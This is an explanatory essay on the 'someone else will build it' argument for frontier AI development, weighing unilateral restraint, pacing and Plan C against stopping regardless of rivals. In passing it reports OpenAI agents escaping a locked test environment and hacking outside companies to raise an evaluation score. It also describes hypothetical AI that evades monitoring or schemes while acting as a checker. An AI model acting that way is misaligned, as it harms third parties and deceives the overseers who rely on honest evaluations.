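# The "someone else will build it" argument and what one AI developer's restraint changes

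## What the argument claims and what counts as restraint

AI companies and governments use the "someone else will build it" argument to justify continuing to develop systems they themselves consider dangerous. They argue that if one of them stopped, others would build the same thing anyway, probably with less care, so stopping would protect nobody. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, described the argument in TIME in 2023 as a worry that if "we" don't sprint ahead, "someone less responsible will", where "we" could mean Western researchers as a whole or the staff of one company. A few months earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that people who fear that somebody will build a machine capable of destroying the world can either try to build a harmless one first, which is the option the argument defends, or try to prevent anyone from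 building one.

### The companies and what they fear

A frontier developer is a company that can train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. In December 2026, the three American frontier developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) named the same three as the companies that would have to coordinate for a short American slowdown.

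Meta follows in the United States, as do Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others in China. A commenter on Abu Baker's post pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on October 23, scored 162 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that mark exactly six months earlier. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the models.

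One way to follow a leading developer closely is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Critics call the Chinese companies that do this "distillation attackers", a label that Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds hard to take seriously. Distillation makes the follower partly dependent on the leader, so it is harder to say what the follower would do if the leader stopped.

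The leaders of these companies are among the people issuing the warnings. In May 2023, as Grace recounted in TIME, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the worry concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that is smarter than its makers and pursues different goals might be impossible to correct.

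Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given two more specific reasons. The first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Each generation helps to build the next, so progress speeds up and people have less time to check the results. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises a June report from Anthropic, which warned that within two years AI systems could design, train and improve their successors on their own. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

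Amodei's other reason is an accident reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

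AI companies don't seem to have invented the danger of AI to sell products. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Still, two events invite cynicism about Anthropic's motives. The Fudan article notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model in November. The evidence that the fear is sincere doesn't settle whether people who hold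 it are also a little too ready to accept reasons for building the technology that suit their own interests.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three factual premises and two conclusions:

1. If this developer stopped, others would build much the same system.
2. They would build it at about the same time.
3. Their system would be no safer.
4. So stopping would remove little or no risk.
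5. So continuing is permissible, or even better than stopping.

Premises 1 to 3 are about replaceability, the degree to which others would supply what an actor declines to supply. Step 4 is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what happens if it doesn't. According to the argument, stopping has almost no counterfactual impact, or a harmful one if the replacements are careless enough.

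People often use the word "inevitable" to cover the first two premises, but inevitability establishes only the first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a camp that believes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is bound to arrive because of some mixture of capitalism, missing regulation and China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". Even if somebody is certain to build a given system by 2040, a company that builds it in 2028 takes away twelve years in which others might have learned to make it safe.

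The step from the three premises to 4 also has a gap. It holds if all the danger is first-builder risk, which depends only on who first builds a sufficiently powerful system. It fails to the extent that there is per-developer risk, which each developer adds by operating, whoever is first. OpenAI's runaway agents are an example of per-developer risk, since they would have been no less hazardous if OpenAI had been in third place. In TIME, Grace described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint too, and less carefully. Even if Bob does sprint, a second sprinter adds to the strain on the ice.

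Getting from 4 to 5 requires a moral premise, roughly that it is acceptable to do a dangerous thing if the danger would be as great without you. Many people who worry about AI are unsure about this. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition, and says he has no confident answer. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that stopping is the obvious thing to do and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason.

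### Four versions

At least four different claims go by the name of this argument, and they don't rest on the same premises.

| Version | Would others build it? | At about the same time? | How careful must the others be? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It makes no difference" | Yes | Yes | No more careful than we are | An extra developer adds no danger of its own |
| "We are safer than whoever would replace us" | Yes | Nearly; a long delay could be worth more than our extra care | Less careful | Our extra care actually works |
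| "We need to be at the frontier to influence it" | There must be others, but they need not replace us | No | Open to improvement | Our influence outweighs the speed we add |
| "Our country must not fall behind" | Yes, in the rival country | Soon enough to overtake us | Worse in what they would do with it | The rival would not agree to stop as well |

The claim that building a system makes no difference can excuse building it but isn't a reason to build it. A similar argument appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had hoped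 its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come.

This argument is easy to confuse with the claim that slowing down would hurt the developer, but none of the premises above concerns the developer's own losses. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That statement is about the harm to a company that slows down. How much a pause hurts the company, even if it ruins it, doesn't determine whether the pause makes the world safer.

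The safety version of the argument gives a positive reason to build, and it needs a stronger form of premise 3, in which the replacement is worse. Soares describes it as the standard excuse that company leaders can't stop AI development but can race more safely than the competition. The comparison has to be with the companies that would take the developer's place, rather than with the least careful developer in the world. If Anthropic left, those companies would be OpenAI and Google.

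Amodei's stated view belongs mainly to the version about influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the "race to the top", Anthropic's name for raising the whole industry's safety practices through example and competition. For instance, when a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) instead infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and means to pause there for alignment research before going on. That plan would depend on Anthropic being safer than the developer that would otherwise take its place.

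The influence version is also hard to reconcile with "it makes no difference". Amodei concedes that influence works better from the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader's presence speeds the others up, its absence should slow them at least somewhat, so premise 2 is not strictly true. A company that claims a large effect on its rivals' safety practices but none on their pace needs to explain the difference.

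Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the national version of the argument in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by Axios. Amodei holds it too, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The feared danger is mostly about power, and an authoritarian government with a perfectly aligned AI would still pose it. The argument is about countries and transfers badly to companies, because if Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be American. Grace's reply to this argument, in TIME, was that the AI itself may win the race, in which case it matters less which country built it.

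Buterin thinks the national version and the safer-company version are functionally the same plan, since in both the good side accelerates to have room to do good before the bad side catches up. They do share that structure, but they need different evidence. Proof that Chinese companies would continue regardless would not help establish whether OpenAI is more reckless than Anthropic.

### Forms of restraint

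Restraint here means any deliberate step back from the frontier. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, uses the word more broadly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he defines "capability restraint" as our ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, and lists it alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. One company can restrain itself even if the world has very little of that ability. Pacing, a milder idea, means deliberately slowing the improvement of capabilities without halting it.

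The main things a single actor can do are these:

- Leave the field, ending frontier development for good.
- Pause training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to do this for a time.
- Delay a model. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next frontier Claude by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, as described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).
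- Withhold a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had sat unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades.
- Refuse a use or a customer. The Information's *AI Agenda* reported in March 2026 that the US Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company asked for assurances about how its technology would be used.
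- Resign, which is the form open to an employee.

A finding about one form of restraint may not hold for another, because each withholds something different. If one company turns a customer down, the customer can easily go to a rival that already sells a comparable model. But that is little evidence about whether a rival could quickly replace the most capable model in existence.

Withholding a model and pausing training are nearly opposites. The owner of a withheld model can still use it to write code and help train a successor, so recursive self-improvement may continue privately, but outsiders can't query the model and so can't distil it. During a training pause, the company develops nothing new, while rivals can keep learning from everything it has already released. Press coverage sometimes confuses the two. The headline of Nolan's article described a pause on a model's release, but Anthropic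 had postponed the start of the model's training.

The effect of restraint also depends on how long it lasts. A six-week delay may be shorter than a developer's lead over its nearest rival, so that no rival releases a comparable model first, but a permanent exit outlasts any lead. A company that delays also keeps its staff. Rojas reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects focused on alignment. If a company closed, its employees would look for other jobs, some of them at rivals.

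When an engineer resigns, the replacement is usually another engineer at the same company, so the question is about hiring. A resignation may affect opinion more than it affects the work, though the effect on opinion may also be harder to measure. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon's recent resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. According to So8res, Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately.

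### The three positions

Scott Alexander, in an essay of October 31, 2026, supplied much of the vocabulary for the current dispute. Plan A is a global pause. Alexander and many of the essay's critics would prefer it to anything else, and they disagree about what to do while it is missing. (Amodei does not share the preference, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".)

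One position is that safety-minded developers should stay at the frontier. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback form of it called Plan C, in which they keep a lead and use it for alignment work just before rivals catch up. A second position is that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do and tell the public why. Alexander opposes this position and labels it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The third position is a conditional or limited pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, would have a company halt its capability work and resume if others fail to follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have the United States pause and negotiate with China. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on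 racing, and then as slowly as it safely could.

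## The case for staying at the frontier

The leading developers act on the view that they should stay at the frontier, and Amodei has defended it in three essays this year. In the latest, from November, Amodei recalls wondering, before Anthropic existed, whether to work on AI at all. Amodei came to think that the probability of disaster depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed, as some people assumed. A developer decides which safeguards stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon, how closely to inspect a model's internals for problems, and whether to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others built carelessly.

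He thinks these choices matter most because a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If only one company could build it, that company could remove the risk by abstaining, but when many can, the others still pose a risk, and a careful company might do more good by changing how they work. Anthropic's founders therefore claimed that the total risk from AI, including everyone else's models, would be lower with their company than without it.

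### The race to the top

Amodei gives three ways one company's care could spread. Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They may also have to match its responsible practices to compete for staff. And when Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of the risks, the public can better oversee the whole industry.

Amodei describes the competition for staff in the most detail. Recruits who turn down other companies tell them why. A company that loses several good researchers because it lacks a safety practice has a commercial reason to adopt it, even if nobody there cares about safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, that many joined because of such a practice, and that customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is implicit and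 decentralised.

His evidence is his own recollection, which matters less than what rivals copied. He names no practice or company, and his statement that rivals became "much more interested" in a practice could mean anything from holding a meeting to adopting a new policy.

The three mechanisms also require different things of a company. A company can publish a safety method without selling a frontier model, though it may need access to one. Pressure through hiring works only if the best researchers want to join the company, and presumably many of them want to work on the best models.

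Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field, but he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So a safety-minded company could perhaps stay close behind the leader, keep much of its influence and do less to accelerate everyone else. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. But he doesn't estimate how large the influence or the acceleration is. Without rough estimates of both, it's hard to tell whether the record supports leading the field or only taking part in it.

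### From "untenable" to pacing

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies slowed down, whether by agreement or by law. Because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce a deal, he couldn't see how anyone would persuade those governments to stop.

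By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He changed his mind because of the arrival of recursive self-improvement and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he added an outline for legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

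He still rejects a halt. In January he ruled out stopping and substantial slowing, and in November he ruled out "stopping or pausing". His view of authoritarian governments has softened a little too. He now wants the United States to negotiate with one of them about safety, though not about a halt.

His pessimism about such deals deserves some of the caution he asks of others. In the January essay, he argued that people who predict AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. The claim that authoritarian governments would never agree to slow down also rests on an argument about incentives.

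Amodei's case rests on the benefits of AI as well as the behaviour of rivals. In the September essay he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of such benefits or places the technology in authoritarian hands.

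The prospect of new cures is a serious reason against a worldwide halt, because more people would die for every year that a halt delayed a cure. It's a much weaker reason for one company to stay at the frontier. If others would build the same systems anyway, they would also find the same cures at about the same time. A company that discounts the harm it does because it is replaceable has to discount the benefits for the same reason.

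### Plan A and Plan C

Amodei hopes to change how everyone builds AI. Scott Alexander's fallback, Plan C, depends instead on one careful company, or a small group of them, being ahead at the critical moment.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticizes the belief that stopping unilaterally is the only ethical course, held with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander applies the label to demands on "alignment-pilled" companies, employees and countries, meaning those convinced that alignment is a grave problem. Under SURA, employees should quit even if they work on alignment or think their company is morally better than its competitors.

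Mowshowitz opposes Alexander's conclusion but tried to summarise the argument in terms that Alexander would accept. It goes roughly like this:

1. Plan A and Plan C need different things. Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying that others have stopped. Plan C needs AI companies that take alignment seriously.
2. Plan A is the best option and people should try for it, but it probably won't happen.
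3. A large share of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which Plan C works.
4. So people should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C as well as they can.
5. SURA wrecks Plan C in order to maximise the chance of getting Plan A.
6. SURA actually lowers the chance of getting Plan A too.

The fifth step follows from what Plan C involves. In the critical account in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the alignment-pilled companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

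Under this plan, the companies in the agreement use their lead to do alignment work, so if the nearest company outside it is six months behind, they have at most six months. A company that takes alignment seriously but leaves the field early has no lead to use. If its concerned employees leave instead, the company may keep its lead but lose the people who would have insisted on using it for safety.

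Simple arithmetic shows which assumptions the argument is sensitive to. Let *p* be the chance that Plan A happens, *a* the chance of survival if it does, and *c* the chance of survival under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not Alexander's.

Suppose that *p* is 10%, *a* is 90% and *c* is 50%. The overall chance is 54%, and Plan C contributes 45 of those 54 points. If a wave of resignations raises *p* to 15% but cuts *c* by a tenth, to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 52%. Now suppose that Plan C is unlikely to work and *c* starts at 10%. The same wave raises *p* to 15% and cuts *c* by a tenth, to 9%, and the overall chance rises from 18% to about 21%.

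People who agree about how unlikely a global pause is can still disagree about quitting, because they may disagree about how hard alignment is or how much damage quitting does. If Alexander's sixth step is right, *p* falls as well, and quitting is the worse choice in both cases.

Mowshowitz accepts the second and third steps, given how uncertain everything is, and agrees that they are Alexander's strongest point. He disputes the fifth and sixth. Extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He also doubts that the fourth step applies to each individual or group, even if it's right for the world as a whole. If he's correct, some people could work only on Plan A while others prepare the fallback.

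*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander has since restated his preferences. His first choice is a pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the companies most committed to alignment arrange among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to. But he doesn't think a failed bargain obliges the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and he wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert on the grounds that war is evil. He also wouldn't want a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

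Pace replies with analogies in which the better side is also doing something dangerous. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had broken up one militia should reward the other or arrest it too.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. An AI that a careful company fails to align could be as deadly as anyone else's, whereas Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to kill everyone after a Ukrainian victory. Alexander's comparisons work to the extent that *c*, the chance that Plan C produces an aligned system, is reasonably high.

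In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) makes a narrower argument about individuals taking alignment jobs. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a candidate worried about existential risk refuses an alignment job, someone equally able who doesn't care about that risk will take it, and development won't slow down at all. Inside the company, the worried candidate could steer research towards methods that might work on superintelligence. Resigning later would also carry more weight with the employer and the public than never having applied.

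A popular employer could plausibly find a replacement who is just as able. It is less obvious that the replacement wouldn't care about the danger, since alignment jobs probably attract people who do. The argument also hardly applies to employees who build capabilities, because their replacements would do the same work whether they worried or not.

Alexander's argument also doesn't apply to every kind of pause. According to Irving, Alexander admits deep in the post that he is arguing against a weak version of the proposal. A company that tried Irving's conditional pause would lose some of its lead, but it could still return to Plan C afterwards.

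### Safety as something a leader can afford

The blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander for more economic reasons. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) writes that the most likely kind of deadly AI would behave like a cancer, evading other AI agents' monitoring for long enough to cause a disaster. It might use biological weapons or convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. A company can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying when a situation looks risky.

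Both are costly, and Decker expects companies to take such measures largely out of conviction. Companies can do so only if they have a lead over the trailing companies and some market power. A lead lets a company delay without being overtaken, and market power lets it charge enough to pay for monitoring. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

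The AI startup Mechanize sponsored the post and used it to advertise jobs. Decker disclosed this and promised that his views were independent of the sponsorship. The sponsorship is worth knowing about, though it doesn't make the economics wrong.

Decker treats safety as a cost that competition discourages, while Amodei thinks a race to the top can make companies compete on it. Amodei also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. Both could be partly right. Researchers may favor employers with a visible safety policy, but a six-month delay to study a model internally could cost a company far more than it gains through recruitment.

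Decker then argues the three points in his title. The first is that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. He reasons that an AI that wiped out humanity would need far more robots than exist to keep itself running, and that a sudden takeoff is unlikely because new models need so much computing power. He concludes that a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead. OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, which now looks silly to Decker, and he expects a pause at today's level of AI to look silly later too.

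The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears within a year would be less disastrous than extinction, but bad enough to justify a delay. Decker's advice also assumes that a lead not used today will still exist in three years, but rivals may catch up even if nobody pauses.

His second point concerns the "raise awareness" half of SURA. Some opponents of AI dislike it for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, and Decker thinks companies will dismiss warnings from a movement made up of such people. The companies would see a call to pause as a ploy, like a request for a ceasefire from an enemy caught off balance. Telling employees that no decent person works at an AI company makes the companies harder to persuade.

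The third point is that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. People would have to rely on AI agents to check other AI agents, and could never prove that the checkers weren't scheming too. A pause until alignment is solved would therefore never end. Decker borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a visitor hears a word whenever a rabbit appears but can never prove that it means "rabbit". People communicate anyway, and Decker thinks they will likewise have to accept alignment that is solved well enough.

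But Plan C has this problem too, because a company that uses its lead to work on alignment can't be certain that it has finished. If it waits to release its AI until just before rivals catch up, their progress determines the release date, whether or not the AI is safe by then.

### The national version

Bessent said that America couldn't pause and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Taken literally, this means no risk of an accident could justify losing the lead. Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but he thinks it can slow down somewhat. The export controls in his plan would presumably help protect the American lead while it does.

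Bessent's reason applies to a pause by the United States alone. It would not count against a joint pause if China were willing to stop too, so Alexander can make a similar argument about unilateral restraint and still want a global pause. His nuclear comparison fits countries better than companies, since a government might fear attack or domination by a rival that kept its weapons.

The American government has been a little more open to cooperation than Bessent's remark suggests. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. But a hotline is a much smaller step than a pause, and how long the United States could slow down alone would still depend on the size of its lead.

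### What would change their minds

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Someone who thinks continuing makes no difference could still justify going on in that case, because other companies would presumably keep trying and one more developer might barely change the outcome. Because Amodei would have Anthropic stop, his defence of the company depends on the belief that its care can work.

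Amodei's condition for stopping is a weak safeguard, however, because a company can be far from knowing how to build something safely without believing doing so is impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, which Axios quoted, Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Neither statement meets Amodei's condition.

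According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of these assumptions: alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Evidence for any of these should move him towards quitting, though he might want evidence for more than one.

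Decker does not say when he would support a pause. By his own estimate, his first point will hold until at least late 2029, but his third would apply equally after that. Bessent's stated reason would no longer apply if China agreed to pause and the United States could verify it.

Halberstadt recommends that people who take alignment jobs publicly state their red lines before they start. A company could do the same, and Anthropic's pledge to pause was a version of this until the company dropped it in February.

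## The case for stopping whatever rivals do

Supporters of an unconditional stop think the chance that a company's product might kill everyone is reason enough for it to stop, even if its rivals carry on. They don't think it should wait until it believes safe AI is impossible. SURA makes the same demand of governments, arguing that if the United States is convinced of the danger, it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to keep racing.

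The case for stopping consists of several separate arguments, and someone who rejects one may still accept another. Mowshowitz thinks he and Alexander disagree less in practice than it seems, since both want a global pause.

### Buying time

Each frontier developer brings dangerous AI closer, both through its own research and by pushing rivals to keep up. If one stops, everyone else may have more time to learn how to align such systems or to agree not to build them.

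In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates the total delay from Anthropic's 14-day waits. He supposes that six generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control of the world. If each wait delays the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.

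Häggström chose assumptions that favour Anthropic. He assumes six generations, which he says may be a gross overestimate. He also assumes that progress stops during each wait and that there is no overhang (a build-up of unused advances that would let progress jump afterwards). But the wait applies only to the new model, so Anthropic's staff could continue capabilities research with older ones. If there were three generations and this research cancelled half of each wait, the total delay would be 21 days.

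Amodei would like the law to require longer waits, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. With Häggström's other assumptions unchanged, those would add 360 to 540 days. But Amodei won't impose them on Anthropic without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström objects mainly to this condition. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". Häggström would normally be delighted to get three extra months of life, but Amodei could also abandon the project altogether.

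After Amodei's September essay, Häggström compared the company to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 when the driver needed to stop, though he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

However, this comparison includes only one developer. The 84 days delay Anthropic's arrival at the dangerous point, and the world may gain much less if OpenAI gets there on its own schedule. The same objection applies to a complete stop by Anthropic, since other developers would continue. How much time a stop gains depends on how much one developer's presence speeds up the rest.

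Another reply Grace listed in 2022 is that slowing down is futile because people would probably just die a few years later. Grace suspects this reflects a bad mental habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. A few more years would be worth having even if disaster were certain, and researchers might use the time to make disaster less likely.

Another reply is that safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as they can and then stop. Plan C has this structure. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it wants to use it, even shorter than the delay Häggström dismisses. Researchers might learn more from a month studying a nearly superintelligent system than from a month of research today, but they would have to learn far more to make up for years of faster progress.

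### What the public concludes

A company that warns of extinction while training its next model gives people a reason to doubt the warning. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin says that someone who thinks AI could destroy the world within three years, and then learns that the people building it at full speed agree, might naturally wonder whether those people had joined a death cult. If the builders stopped, the public would no longer see them acting against their own warning.

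Mowshowitz considers it obvious that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm works. Jacob Coxon's resignation did at least come up when Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei. But the argument for stopping depends on changing what a government is willing to do, and a resignation can get attention without doing that.

Grace has found people easier to persuade than AI researchers tend to expect. She used to discuss the risk with Uber drivers and other strangers, and some were already worried, including a make-up artist who ranted to her about it at length. These anecdotes from 2022 are weak evidence against the idea that only specialists can follow the argument.

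She also thinks that a change in opinion could slow AI without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because people know it's a bad idea. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more attractive, because it isn't done. Norms about acceptable political speech spread partly because people fear being punished if they don't enforce them. Similar pressures could affect which jobs researchers take, what companies allow and what laws countries pass.

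The comparison with sand fits a machine that everyone recognises as deadly. But a company is usually deciding only whether to train a model somewhat better than its last one, and so far companies have usually benefited from doing so. Stigma might still work here, since it can discourage even people who would profit from building the model.

Alexander thinks that a campaign for unilateral stopping would make even a global pause less likely. In 2022 he raised related objections, which Grace summarises. He argued that criticising AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so reckless ones build advanced AI first. He also argued that it betrays AI researchers who are friends of the safety community and whose goodwill is useful. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, similarly feared that researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

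Grace replies that the researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and that about half of those surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. If advocates fear retaliation, she wants them to say so rather than describe their own caution as a betrayal. This answers the complaint about friendship well, but it doesn't address the worry that a campaign might persuade only the careful companies to leave.

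Mowshowitz concedes part of that worry, saying that extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C. If everyone Alexander has in mind stopped, no company that took alignment seriously would be left to carry out the plan. A smaller step needn't do such harm. If one researcher resigns publicly, for example, the company stays in business and its managers might become more cautious.

He also thinks the preparations Alexander assigns to one plan help the other too, though not equally. A politician who understands the danger could press for a treaty and, if that failed, still support a careful company's decision to delay.

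Mowshowitz respects the view that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, but he isn't fully convinced and allows that it could be difficult but very doable. He also suggests that building superintelligence might end in disaster even if somebody solved alignment. In that case Plan C could succeed at alignment and still fail to save anyone, which would strengthen the argument for stopping early.

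### Rules that both sides can follow

Buterin objects that Plan C fails the Golden Rule. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he takes much of his argument from Alexander's own writing in the 2010s.

In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander described logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric because they work equally well for people who are wrong, so anyone who relies on them can win only by coincidence. Buterin writes that Plan C "is not a beautiful weapon". More computing power speeds up research at careless companies as well as careful ones.

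Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe they are the most careful developer and therefore try to widen their lead. They can't all succeed. If they speed up equally, nobody gains a lead and all three reach dangerous AI sooner, with less alignment research done. If all three instead followed a rule of stopping regardless of what rivals do, frontier AI development in the US would stop.

Buterin suspects that sincere disagreement of this kind is normal. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the fight over the size of Bitcoin's blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions. According to the podcast, such conflicts are between two ideals, each with believers who have staked everything on it. If most conflicts are like this, being sure that one is right is a weak justification for defeating the other side. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his essay as a whole.

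In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander answers that the better side needn't surrender when a bargain fails. He adds Twitter to his comparisons with elections, war and nuclear weapons. He hates Twitter and wishes nobody used it, but he stays and doesn't ask honest people to leave, because worse people would then dominate public debate.

This answers much of Buterin's argument. If every developer followed the rule "offer a joint pause, and continue only if the others refuse", the race would end, just as it would if every developer stopped. But if some developers follow neither rule, those who stop unconditionally leave AI development to them, while Alexander's careful companies continue. A conditional pause falls between the two. A weakness of Alexander's rule is that each company decides for itself when bargaining has failed, and a company with a valuable product has an incentive to decide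 that early.

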